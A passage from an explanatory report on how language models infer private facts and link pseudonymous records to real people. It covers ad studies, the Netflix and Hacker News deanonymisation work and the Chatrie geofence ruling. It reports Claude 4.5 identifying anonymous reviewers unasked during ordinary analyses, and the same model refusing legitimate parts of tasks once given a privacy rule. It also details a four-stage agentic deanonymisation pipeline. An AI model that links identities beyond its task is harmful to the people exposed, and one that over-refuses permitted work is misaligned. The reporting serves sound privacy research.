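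How well the model appears to predict party preference depends on the baseline. The national baseline, which predicts the conservative Coalition for everyone, was right for only 28 of the 891 volunteers. The model's 39.9% accuracy is nearly 13 times the baseline's, but less than three percentage points better than predicting Labor for everyone.

An observer would not know in advance that the volunteers leaned towards Labor, so the last column is a demanding standard. The model scored 24% on macro F1, which weights small and large parties equally, while guessing "Labor" for everyone would score about 11%. The ads seem to contain some information about people's politics, but not enough to identify most people's party.

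The evidence is much stronger for age. The model chose the right age bracket twice as often as either baseline, and it was off by 0.85 of a bracket on average, compared with about 1.6 for always guessing the middle bracket. For income, it was off by 2.7 brackets, compared with about 3.1 for the middle bracket, so the ads revealed very little about income.

Telling the model about Australian society changed none of these accuracies by more than two percentage points. Shuffling the ads lowered accuracy by about three points for age and four for gender but made little difference to the other attributes. Accuracy depended mainly on which ads a person saw, rather than when they saw them.

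### One browsing session

According to Chen and colleagues, an observer can build a useful profile of someone from a single session, which in their data contained about seven ads on average. From one session, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right about gender 59% of the time and about the age bracket 20% of the time, compared with 75% and 41% from a person's full history. Its average error for age from one session was 1.64 brackets, about the same as always guessing the middle bracket, so the model could infer almost nothing about age from so few ads.

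Newer models did better in a smaller test. Six people guessed the same attributes from the ads in 100 sessions, and several models guessed them from written descriptions of those ads.

| Attribute | Six people, average | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 73.7% | 60% | 76% | 75% |
| Age | 21.8% | 30% | 31% | 30% |
| Education | 33.7% | 47% | 46% | 51% |
| Employment | 37.8% | 51% | 51% | 53% |
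| Party preference | 25.0% | 32% | 25% | 31% |
| Income | 8.5% | 6% | 11% | 8% |

With only 100 sessions, differences of a few points could easily be chance, so GPT-5 and the human raters were about equally good at guessing gender. The models were clearly better at guessing education and employment, but the human raters set a low standard. The researchers chose the sessions to match the make-up of the volunteers, so always guessing "bachelor's degree" would have been right about 41% of the time, more often than the human raters were. Always guessing "Labor" for political party would have beaten every model and the human average.

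The claim about short sessions holds for gender and, to some extent, for employment and age, at least with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It does not hold for politics or income.

The low cost is the more worrying result, because it could let an observer with a large audience tolerate frequent errors. Analysing 100 sessions with Gemini 2.0 Flash cost about 18 cents and took a little over two minutes. A person needed two hours, which would cost $40 at $20 an hour, so the model was 223 times cheaper and 52 times faster. At the model's rate, analysing every session in the study would cost about $114, or 13 cents per volunteer.

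Facebook does not need this method because it already holds the data behind the ads. Chen and colleagues are more concerned about browser extensions, such as ad blockers and coupon finders, which need permission to read web pages. An extension could pass the ads to a language model without the user or Facebook noticing. Chen and colleagues show that this is feasible, but they do not report any extension doing it. All the volunteers used Facebook on a desktop browser, and ads on phones may reveal more or less.

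### Do people see it coming?

A person can meaningfully consent to an inference only if they have some idea that it is possible. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether 240 people in the United States could recognise what a language model might infer from short comments. Each participant read four comments and judged how likely it was that a model could infer each of eight attributes, including age, occupation and place of birth. Each comment revealed one of the eight attributes.

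When a comment revealed an attribute, participants recognised this 48% of the time. Random answers would have been right 40% of the time, because two of the five possible answers counted as a yes. Participants recognised location in 67% of cases but occupation in only 21%. They were better at ruling out attributes that a comment did not reveal, and their combined scores imply that they did so correctly about 68% of the time.

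Wang and colleagues then told participants which attribute the comment gave away and asked them to rewrite it. Only 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. Participants often changed the wording but left the clue in place. In one comment, the writer said that an MBA had created opportunities in their career. One participant hid the qualification by replacing "MBA" with "my degree", but another removed the mention of a career and kept "MBA".

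The comments were synthetic, and the participants knew the survey was about privacy. In ordinary life people might be even less alert, though they might also take more care with their own secrets. Judging what a single sentence reveals is probably easier than judging what thousands of calendar entries reveal together.

People may not object to such inferences when they see them. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences drawn from their chat histories. Participants rated 77% of the inferences accurate, though this measure has the same weaknesses as any self-rating. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

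Among inferences that participants found intrusive, they were much less comfortable with those that surprised them (an average rating of 1.7) than with those they expected (3.2). Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for the chatbot company using it to improve conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act for the user. One participant reasoned that they had chosen to accept the company's intrusion in return for help with emails, but had made no such agreement with an advertiser.

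### What a permission prompt leaves out

When an Android app requests access to a calendar, the user sees a standard prompt to allow or refuse it. Apple also requires developers to give a reason, which usually describes a benefit. Neither prompt describes what someone could infer from the calendar, and neither company can check what a developer does with the data on its own servers. A user who taps "allow" has agreed to share appointments, perhaps without realising that they could also reveal a diagnosis or a relative's pregnancy.

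Seeing actual inferences changed what Priva-See's participants said they would share. Before and after the test, they rated how comfortable they would be giving a social media app access to each kind of data. For a typical participant, the odds of giving a higher comfort rating fell by about two-thirds for photos and 40% for contacts. About half said they would change how they granted permissions. The study had no control group, and some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. They also answered immediately after the test, so the effect may fade.

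Radway and colleagues recommend that permission prompts describe the consequences of sharing as well as the benefits. A location prompt, for instance, could warn that the app can probably work out where the user lives and works. They also suggest that phones flag new sensitive items, such as a photo of a medical bill, and record each photo an app opens.

Better warnings would help, but probably not much if every app displayed the same one. People already approve prompts out of habit, and Monteiro and colleagues caution that asking them to approve every use could become an unreasonable burden. Giving apps less data seems more reliable because users do not have to predict anything. Someone who wants to send one photo could share only that photo. Priva-See relied so heavily on explicit entries that withholding the rest of the album and the calendar would have removed most of what it found.

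That would not protect the sister-in-law, whose privacy depends on someone else's settings. It would not help with ads either, because Facebook chooses them and users cannot edit them. In UNSW Media's *Think online ads are harmless?* (2026), Baiyu Chen, the ad study's lead author, advises people to be cautious with browser extensions, limit their permissions and use the available ad settings. Chen adds that users cannot fully solve the problem themselves, because they cannot easily opt out of online advertising.

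## Linking pseudonymous accounts and sparse ratings to real people

Calendar apps can usually identify their users, but people on Reddit and similar forums write under invented names, often about things they would not discuss at work, and trust that nobody will bother to identify them. For a long time, identifying an anonymous person took either a skilled investigator or unusually tidy data, such as the data Netflix published in 2006.

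### A film that few people have seen

Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million for a better way to predict which films its customers would like. To help contestants, it released about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, roughly an eighth of its customers, replacing each name with a number. It told the public that it had removed all identifying information and left only ratings and dates.

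Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, measured how much an observer would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. Their observer knows a few films the person watched, roughly how much the person liked them, and roughly when. The method compares this with every record. For each known film that a record contains, it adds to the record's score

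w × (e^(−Δr ÷ 1.5) + e^(−Δd ÷ 30))

Here Δr is the difference in stars and Δd is the difference in days, so a close but inexact match still counts. The weight w is 1 ÷ ln n, where n is the number of subscribers who rated the film, so obscure films count more.

Suppose a colleague mentions an obscure documentary, which 100 subscribers rated, and a blockbuster, which 100,000 rated. The weights are 0.217 and 0.087. Three records might score as follows:

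| Record | Documentary | Blockbuster | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | same stars, 3 days out | 1 star and 15 days out | 0.51 |
| B | same stars, 3 days out | 2 stars and 60 days out | 0.45 |
| C | not rated | exact match | 0.17 |

Record C fits the blockbuster perfectly but scores only a third as much as A, because so many people saw the blockbuster.

The method reports a match only if the highest score exceeds the second highest by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. If the standard deviation here is 0.05, A's score is about 1.25 standard deviations above B's, so the method reports no match. If B were not in the data, A's score would be nearly seven standard deviations above C's, and the method would report A as the match.

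The method had to be able to return no match, because seven out of eight Netflix customers were not in the published data. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this by deleting the record they were looking for and running the search again. The method usually returned no match.

The method singled out 99% of subscribers from eight films, two of which could be completely wrong, and dates accurate to two weeks. Two films with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%. Without dates, it singled out 84% if the observer was right about six of eight films outside the 500 most popular. As in most studies of location traces, the details the observer was assumed to know came from the records themselves, so these figures measure how unique the records are.

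In a much smaller test with a second source, Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the data with the public ratings of a few dozen IMDb users and found two matches. These scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next best records, while the gap for nearly all the other users was 2 or less. Nobody confirmed the two matches, but gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers' inferences about one of the two users are far less certain. They guessed at his politics and religion from his opinions of a few films, and suggested that his dislike of *Super Size Me*, a documentary about fast food, might be a clue to his weight.

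### Language models try the Netflix data

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave LLM agents a version of this task in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, with general instructions instead of a scoring formula. They drew 1,000 Netflix subscribers at random, took between two and eight ratings from one of them, changed about half of those ratings by a star and shifted the dates by up to 21 days. The agents, which ran on GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, both from 2025, had to find the subscriber. They could run code but not search the web.

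| Ratings known | Classical method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7–97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

Ko and colleagues emphasise the first row, where GPT-5 found 79.2% of subscribers and the classical method found 56.0%. That version of the classical method allowed for date errors of only up to 14 days, although the researchers had shifted dates by up to 21. With a 21-day tolerance, it found 60.2%, which reduces GPT-5's lead to about 19 percentage points. Claude 4.5 did slightly worse than the classical method, and its results varied widely between samples. With four or more ratings, there was little room for improvement.

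These success rates count both wrong answers and abstentions as failures. The classical method includes a rule for abstaining, and Claude 4.5 often failed to narrow several candidates to one, so part of GPT-5's lead may come from guessing more often, but there are no precision figures to confirm this. The pool of 1,000 people is also far smaller than the 480,189 in the original data. The more important change is probably that someone with no training in statistics could now attempt the task.

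The same team also tested search histories that the internet company AOL published in 2006 with numbers in place of names. They removed histories in which people seemed to have searched for themselves, then chose 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. In 10 cases, an agent with web access, running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro (2025), proposed an identity that the researchers could support with public evidence. The researchers chose histories that looked promising and did not check the identities with the people concerned, so 10 out of 40 is not an estimate of the share of AOL users an agent could name.

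### Identifying someone without being asked

An agent might also identify people while doing another task. To test this, Ko and colleagues built InferLink, a set of invented office tasks that each come with two tables of ten people. One table lists identified people, such as customers and their purchases, and the other lists anonymous people, such as product reviewers. Exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five kinds of information, two of them rare enough to identify that person.

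The researchers kept the tables the same and changed the request. The figures below show how often each model identified the person who was in both tables, averaged over 60 pairs.

| What the user asked for | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Anyone who is in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| One particular person's anonymous record | 72% | 85% | 98% |

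In the first row, the user might only want to know whether customers who write reviews spend more, but Claude 4.5 usually identified the anonymous reviewer. An analyst who wasn't trying to identify anyone could therefore get a report that links a customer's anonymous complaints to their account.

The test's design makes linking more likely than it would be in most offices. Ko and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that needed both tables, such as working out whether reviewers spend more, which is hard to do without connecting reviews to purchases. Each table also has just ten people, so the overlap is easy to spot. The test shows that models often fail to treat linking as something to avoid, but the rate of linking on real company data could be much lower.

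Claude 4.5 linked anonymous records to people far less often when given a standing instruction not to. On ordinary analyses, its linking rate fell from 77% to 7%, while the share of tasks it completed fell only from 97% to 92%. When the user asked about one particular person, the linking rate fell from 98% to 3%, but task completion fell from 99% to 45% because the model also began refusing legitimate parts of the work. GPT-5's task completion fell much less, from 87% to 82%.

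### From forum posts to names

Lermen and colleagues studied 338 people who had linked to their LinkedIn pages from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. A language model summarised their posts, and the researchers removed direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%, and abstained on nearly all the others. The cost was $1 to $4 per profile, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

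In a larger experiment without web search, they went in the opposite direction. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The search had four stages:

- **Extract.** A language model condenses a user's posts into a short biography, which might describe a database engineer in Leeds who used to be a nurse and keeps bees.
- **Search.** Software turns each biography into a list of numbers, so that biographies with similar meanings get similar numbers, and retrieves the closest ones.
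- **Reason.** One model picks the most plausible candidate from this shortlist, or none. A more capable model checks the choice against everything else in the two profiles.
- **Calibrate.** The second model states how confident it is, and the observer ignores any match below a threshold.

The reasoning stage used Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, both released in late 2025.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
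|---|---|---|
| Classical method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| First two stages only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Similarity search was good at producing a shortlist but poor at distinguishing correct top matches from incorrect ones, and the last two stages corrected that. The classical method had the same weakness. It ranked the right account first for 5.1% of people, but its scores did little to separate those matches from the wrong ones.

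The comparison somewhat disadvantages the classical method, which Narayanan and Shmatikov designed for ratings but which was applied here to 332 attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers. The 45.1% figure is also uncertain, because a separate analysis in the same paper gives 33.0% for the same precision and number of candidates. Either figure is hundreds of times the classical result.

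Lermen and colleagues ran a fairer test on film discussions. They took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted in both the main film forum and smaller ones, and treated each user's two sets of posts as separate accounts. The language models and the classical method both saw only the films each person had discussed, with approximate ratings and dates. At 99% precision, the language models matched 2.8% of users and the classical method matched none. At 90% precision, the language models matched 8.5%.

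Nearly half of these users had discussed only one film in both places. At 90% precision, the models matched 3.1% of the people with one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. Someone who posts a few opinions under a second name is still fairly safe from this method, but becomes less safe as they post more.

### Careful users, bigger crowds and people who are not there

Most people with something to hide would be harder to name than the 338 Hacker News users, who had made no secret of their identity. The summaries also still contained employers, universities, colleagues' names and local cafés, most of which a whistleblower would probably leave out. The agent did worse on 36 Reddit users who had asked for advice on software careers. It named nine correctly and one wrongly and abstained on 26, apparently because many of them had discussed the industry in general terms without mentioning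 their own employers or projects.

The test closest to real conditions used interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some personal details. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It proposed 11 names, and the researchers judged nine to be right by comparing the interviews with public academic profiles. Ko and colleagues identified six scientists from the same collection. The interviews were realistic test material in that none of these scientists had linked the interview to their own name, but people don't typically describe unpublished work in such detail on pseudonymous accounts.

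Adding more candidates made the task harder, but only gradually. In the Hacker News experiment, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to their results:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ N

N is the number of candidates, so the line falls about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase. It gives 45% for a million candidates, which seems a reasonable guess. It gives 27% for 100 million, but that extends the line more than a thousandfold beyond the data, and the pattern may not hold.

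A more serious problem is that matches are rare, because most pseudonymous users will not be on any particular list. To study this, the researchers split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part, a year apart, and tried to match them. They also included 5,000 people who had no later part to match. They calculated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, the method would find 9% of those matches at 90% precision.

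That estimate goes further than 5,000 people can support. To keep 90% precision when matches are so rare, the method could wrongly match only about one in a million people who have no match. A test on 5,000 such people cannot detect an error rate that low. Even if it produced no false matches at all, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.06%, in which case precision would be

(0.0001 × 0.09) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.09 + 0.9999 × 0.0006) ≈ 0.015

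or 1.5%. The 9% is probably the share of people whose correct match scored higher than every false match in the test. If one person in a hundred had a match, the same calculation gives a precision of about 60%, so the method could still be useful to someone with a well-chosen list. An employer trying to find out which of its staff wrote a post has a much better list than someone searching the whole internet.

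### What people write

Language models were already good at the first stage of this work. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on comments by 520 Reddit users, asking them to infer eight attributes, including age, sex, occupation, income and location. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct. It got sex right 97.8% of the time, location 86.2% and income 62.5%. The researchers estimate that the models were about 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than people.

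Some of the clues were subtle. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", which GPT-4 recognises as a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. When the researchers ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes place names and other personal details, GPT-4 could still infer the location about 55% of the time.

"Correct" here means that the model agreed with the researchers, who had read the comments but never learned the users' real details. They scored only the attributes they felt reasonably sure of, which came to 1,066 out of a possible 4,160. So the 85.5% is the model's success rate on facts that a careful human reader could also infer. For the other three-quarters of the attributes, the comments may have revealed nothing, or the model may have made confident mistakes that the researchers didn't count.

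### What the activity record adds

A forum account also leaves metadata, such as when its owner posts and in which communities. As a baseline for their split Reddit histories, Lermen and colleagues tested a classical method that used only the communities people had posted in. It matched almost nobody at 90% precision. Language models that also used the comments matched about a third of users at 99% precision. Some of that gap comes from better methods rather than better data, but it suggests that most of the identifying information was in the text.

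The Netflix attack linked accounts without using any text. One of its two IMDb matches depended mainly on ratings and the other mainly on dates. A date was useful because it was attached to a particular film and both sites recorded it. The time of an ordinary forum post rarely has a matching record elsewhere.

Perez, Musolesi and Stringhini (2018), in *You Are Your Metadata*, matched tweets to the right one of 10,000 Twitter accounts with 96.7% accuracy using only the tweets' metadata. But that metadata included the time the account was created, which never changes, and its number of followers, which changes slowly. One of their methods was right 47.6% of the time using only the numbers of followers and accounts followed. These results are a good reason not to publish tweets with the names removed and the metadata left in. They are much weaker evidence that two accounts can be linked, because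 a person's second account has its own creation date and followers.

Posting times can suggest where people live, since most people sleep at night. *Reddit's Globalization over Twenty Years* (Della Negra, Cinelli and Samory, 2026) tested this on 1,134 Reddit communities devoted to particular places. Its simplest method assumes a community is quietest at 4 a.m. local time. If activity is lowest at 9:00 Universal Time, local time would be five hours behind, which fits New York in winter. This method was exactly right only 22% of the time, but its average error was about an hour.

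The best method compared a community's activity over the whole day with that of communities in known time zones. It was exactly right 74% of the time, with an average error of 0.48 hours. Random guesses weighted by each time zone's frequency were right 13% of the time, with an average error of 4.63 hours. Always choosing the most common zone would have been a stronger baseline, but it would have been right at most about 36% of the time. One of the biggest errors was for the forum about Pyongyang, which the method placed on the wrong side of the world because the people who post there do not live in North Korea.

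Della Negra and colleagues report these results for communities and make no claim about individuals. An earlier study, *Time-Zone Geolocation of Crowds in the Dark Web*, also located groups of forum visitors. One person's posts are fewer and less regular than a group's, and a night-shift nurse in London could look like someone in Sydney. Neither study measured how often an observer would place an individual in the wrong time zone, so precise claims about where an anonymous poster lives deserve suspicion if they are based on posting hours alone.

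Even a correct time zone narrows the search only a little. In *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, a look back on their Netflix work, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) noted that 33 bits of information are enough to single out anyone in the world, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Knowing which of 24 time zones a person lives in provides at most 4.6 bits on average. The zone that includes Denmark and Italy also includes Algeria and Cameroon. But the time zone could help an observer choose between two candidates whom the text had already suggested, one in Denmark and one in Canada.

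### Refusals and rules

By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all prohibited users from violating other people's privacy. A company can enforce such a rule by training its models to refuse, or by watching for accounts that break it. Refusals were uncommon in the experiments. When Staab and colleagues asked models to infer personal attributes in 2023, OpenAI's and Meta's models never refused, while Anthropic's refused 2.8% of the time and Google's 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals concerned comments about subjects such as domestic violence, so they may have had little to do with privacy.

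Models from 2025 were not much stricter in InferLink, even when the user openly asked them to identify someone. Claude 4.5 refused at most 10% of the time in any version of the test. GPT-5 usually refused 10% of the time or less, but it refused 25% of the time when the user named a person and the tables contained places and times. Ko and colleagues suggest that this combination looked more like tracking someone. Understandably, no model refused an ordinary analysis, but Claude 4.5 identified people during those tasks without being asked. A rule about what users may request does not cover such identifications, but the standing privacy instruction did reduce them.

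Refusals may have stopped some attempts to name the scientists in Anthropic's interviews. The agent gave no name for 22 of the 33, but Lermen and colleagues do not separate refusals from cases where it found too little evidence. They expect better safeguards to help somewhat but doubt that AI companies can block this kind of use altogether. Existing safeguards did not prevent their experiments, which supports that view.

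Forums can make large-scale searches harder by limiting downloads and detecting automated copying. These measures would do little to protect someone who has already been singled out, because a stalker needs only one account's posts. For companies that release supposedly anonymous data, Narayanan and Shmatikov recommend reversing the burden of proof, so that the company must show that nobody can link the records to individuals. Netflix would have struggled to show that in 2006, because when the two researchers compared its published data with the real rating histories of two acquaintances, they found at most 1 of 306 ratings altered in one and 5 of 229 in the other.

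## Chatrie v. United States and the law on facts that are inferred

Company policies and model refusals can't stop a government from inferring private facts from records it obtains itself. In the United States, the main constitutional limit on what officials can obtain is the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and usually requires police to get a warrant before searching for evidence of a crime. For decades it did little to protect records held by companies. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search when they obtain someone's phone location history from Google, even if it covers only two hours.

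### A robbery and 19 phones

On 20 May 2019 a gunman robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and left on foot with $195,000. Witnesses and security cameras showed that he had come from the corner of a neighbouring church, apparently talking on a phone. Police had no other leads, so in June they applied for a geofence warrant, which starts with a place instead of a suspect. It orders a company to provide data about every phone inside a virtual boundary around the time of a crime.

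The boundary was a circle with a 150-metre radius, which included the church as well as the credit union. More than 500 million people had turned on Google's Location History. The service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on.

| Step | What Google supplied | Users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positions inside the circle from 4:20 to 5:20 p.m., without names | 19 |
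| 2 | Positions anywhere from 3:50 to 5:50 p.m., without names | 9 |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | 3 |

One of the three was Okello Chatrie. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right afterwards. The police seem to have found the right man, since the main dissent mentions a confession, a matching gun and nearly $100,000 in bands signed by the teller.

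One success is little evidence of how precise geofence warrants are. Google received 982 of them in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, but the Court noted some uncertainty about how often they work. NBC News reported in 2020 that a geofence warrant in Florida had led to an innocent man becoming a burglary suspect. He had cycled past the victim's house three times in an hour.

Leaving out names gave people only limited protection. With a record every two minutes, step two could supply about 60 positions per person. For three of the nine people, the data showed trips to or from places including homes, a school and a hospital. The Swiss experiment showed that trips home can be enough to name someone. The police first asked for the extra data and account details of all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

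### The third-party doctrine and its first big exception

Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), courts have asked whether the government intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose that expectation when they hand information to somebody else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled phone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). It reasoned that customers had voluntarily given a company this information and accepted the risk that the company would pass it on. The Stanford researchers inferred a volunteer's heart condition from the kind of phone records at issue in *Smith*.

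*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made a large exception. Police had obtained, without a warrant, records of the cell towers that a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held 5–4 that obtaining seven days of such records is a search. It reasoned that a log of someone's movements reveals far more than a list of cheques, and that people do not really choose to share it, because they can hardly take part in modern life without a phone.

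The justices called their decision narrow. In a passage that Solove (2026) quotes in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, they declined to rule on collection for national security or on "tower dumps", which list every phone that connected to a tower during a given period.

### The mosaic argument

*Carpenter* drew on the mosaic theory, which holds that collecting many pieces of information can be a search even if collecting each piece is not. Police may follow a car along a public road without a warrant, because anybody could see it. But in 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that police had conducted a search when they tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. The court reasoned that no stranger would observe a whole month of someone's journeys, and that a month reveals habits, such as weekly churchgoing or heavy drinking, that a single trip does not.

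In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court upheld the appeals court's result because the police had trespassed by attaching a GPS device to a car. Five justices also agreed that long-term GPS tracking invades a reasonable expectation of privacy.

Bayes' rule explains how the pieces add up. Suppose that 1% of people are having regular hospital treatment, and that they are ten times as likely as anyone else to be at the hospital on a given Monday. If an observer sees a person there on n Mondays in a row, the odds that the person is a regular patient are

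odds = (1 ÷ 99) × 10ⁿ

The probability is 9% after one Monday, 50% after two, 91% after three and 99% after four. This calculation treats each Monday as independent evidence, which would be a mistake if the person were a hospital cleaner, because the same job could explain every visit.

The example also illustrates the main objection to the theory, which is that nobody can say how much observation counts as a search. The probability keeps rising, and no particular Monday is the threshold. In *Jones*, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that four weeks was surely too long but did not say what would be short enough. *Carpenter* held that seven days was enough to count as a search and left shorter periods undecided. In a 2012 article, the law professor Orin Kerr, a leading critic of the theory, also asked how courts should combine different kinds of surveillance.

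Defenders can reply that courts often set somewhat arbitrary limits. For example, police generally have 48 hours after an arrest without a warrant to get a judge to confirm that they had good grounds. A rough limit may be better than none, but police need to know it in advance.

### Why two hours was enough

In *Chatrie*, the government used the logic of the mosaic argument against the defendant. It argued that two hours of movements reveal little about a person's life, since a single stop at a doctor's office does not show why the person went. That is true, and the unexplained calls to a clinic in the Stanford study had the same limitation.

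Justice Elena Kagan, writing for herself and four other justices, replied that some single trips are private in themselves, such as a visit to an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer, and that a geofence lets police see who goes to those places. She added that the Fourth Amendment has never required a minimum amount of information. In *Katz*, the police obtained only 18 minutes of recordings. A two-hour limit also doesn't restrict surveillance much if police can choose the two hours, with hindsight, from a record of all of a person's movements.

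Kagan also described the problems with letting police obtain a limited period of data without a warrant. If the limit were six hours, an officer might ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12:30 to 6:30 p.m. By protecting phone location data regardless of the length of time it covers, the majority avoided the mosaic theory's main difficulty, at least for this kind of record.

The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History, and that only about a third of Google account holders had done so. Kagan answered that Google repeatedly prompts people to turn it on, often warning that their device will not "work correctly" otherwise, without telling them how often it will record their location. Nearly everything people do on a smartphone, including sending an email or adding a calendar entry, involves a similar choice. In her view, people do not give up their privacy by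 doing "the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

That reasoning could reach well beyond location. Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court's Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026) concludes that the ruling sharply limits the third-party doctrine, and Solove agrees. The ruling would probably protect the calendars and photos that Priva-See read, and perhaps conversations with chatbots, if police sought them from a company without a warrant.

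### Property, choice and the line that remains

Justice Neil Gorsuch provided the sixth vote but rejected the privacy test, which he considers too vague to apply. He would ask whether the data belonged to Chatrie. Google called it "your" information in its terms and let him edit, export or delete it, so Gorsuch counted it among the "effects" that the Fourth Amendment protects.

Alito, dissenting, compared Google to the bank in *Miller*. Chatrie had let Google use his location for its own business, including advertising, in return for a service that his phone could work without. The data covered two hours, and the geofence centred on a public place. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined this part of the dissent. She wrote that she had no quarrel with *Carpenter* but that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed data about his public movements.

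Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part arguing that the Court should not have decided the case. Alito thought the ruling would almost certainly make no difference to Chatrie's conviction. The ruling also concerned an obsolete procedure, because Google began storing Location History on users' devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data.

In a section that no other justice joined, Alito argued that the majority had created new problems about where to draw the line. Card payments can show that someone visited a psychiatrist or gave money to a church, yet under *Miller* the Fourth Amendment does not require a warrant for bank records. He asked whether police now need a warrant for Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments, and how courts should treat location data from Apple Pay, questions the majority did not answer.

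This inconsistency is a serious weakness in the ruling, because a purchase can reveal as much as a location ping. But it does not necessarily support Alito's conclusion, since courts could also resolve it by protecting both bank records and location data.

### Was this warrant valid?

Police may search with a valid warrant, and the justices left the federal appeals court for Virginia to decide whether this warrant was valid. A warrant must rest on probable cause, which the Court describes as a "fair probability" of finding evidence, and must specify what the police may search.

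Whether there was probable cause depends largely on whether a court considers the database as a whole or each person in it. The government argued that it had probable cause to believe Google had information that would help solve the crime. But if exactly one of the 19 users was the robber, the average probability of guilt was about 5% at step one, 11% at step two and 33% at step three. Courts avoid setting a percentage for probable cause, but 5% would be a weak basis for searching an individual's records.

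Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least steps two and three were unlawful. The warrant said only that officers would "attempt to narrow down the list", without setting criteria or requiring them to return to the magistrate. Kerr (2026) supported the government in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*. He considered the warrant specific enough at step one, but found it unclear whether the warrant was valid at step two.

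Chatrie may not benefit even if the warrant was invalid, because courts can admit evidence when officers reasonably relied on a warrant that turns out to be defective. The trial judge admitted the location data for that reason.

Other courts have been stricter. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ruled in 2024 that geofence warrants are unconstitutional. In August 2026, Techdirt's *3rd party doctrine* page reported that a federal judge in Mississippi had also rejected warrants for tower dumps.

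### Data the government buys

The FBI told the Senate in 2026 that it still buys location data, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It's Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026). *Chatrie* does not address such purchases, and Solove answers "Maybe" to the question of whether they remain legal.

The government can argue that buying data differs from compelling a company to hand it over. Kagan wrote that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" location data. A broker sells it willingly, and older cases generally let police use what a private party gives them on its own initiative. People also have less control over a broker's file than Chatrie had over his Location History, because most do not know the file exists and cannot edit it. That would weaken an argument based on Gorsuch's view of property.

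On the other side, the majority concluded that the government conducts a search when it "accesses" historical phone location data. Purchased data can be just as precise and lets officials look back just as easily. It would be odd if police needed a warrant to get two hours of data from Google but could buy two years of it from a broker. This seems the stronger argument, but courts may not settle the question soon, because people rarely learn that an agency has bought their data. Meanwhile, Google's move to storing location data on users' devices could make brokers more attractive to investigators.

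### Inferences from data already held

The Fourth Amendment mainly limits how officials get information, and courts have not usually treated later analysis of lawfully held data as a separate search. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), police measured the heat coming from a house to find out whether someone was growing marijuana inside. The Supreme Court held that this was a search even though the police had to infer what the heat meant, and *Carpenter* repeated the point. Officials therefore cannot excuse an unlawful search by saying that they had to interpret the data.

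The Supreme Court has not decided whether inferring private facts from lawfully obtained records can count as a search. Suppose an agency lawfully obtains a year of someone's bank records without a warrant and has a language model infer where that person sleeps, prays and sees a doctor. The agency would have reconstructed much of what *Chatrie* protects without obtaining any phone location data.

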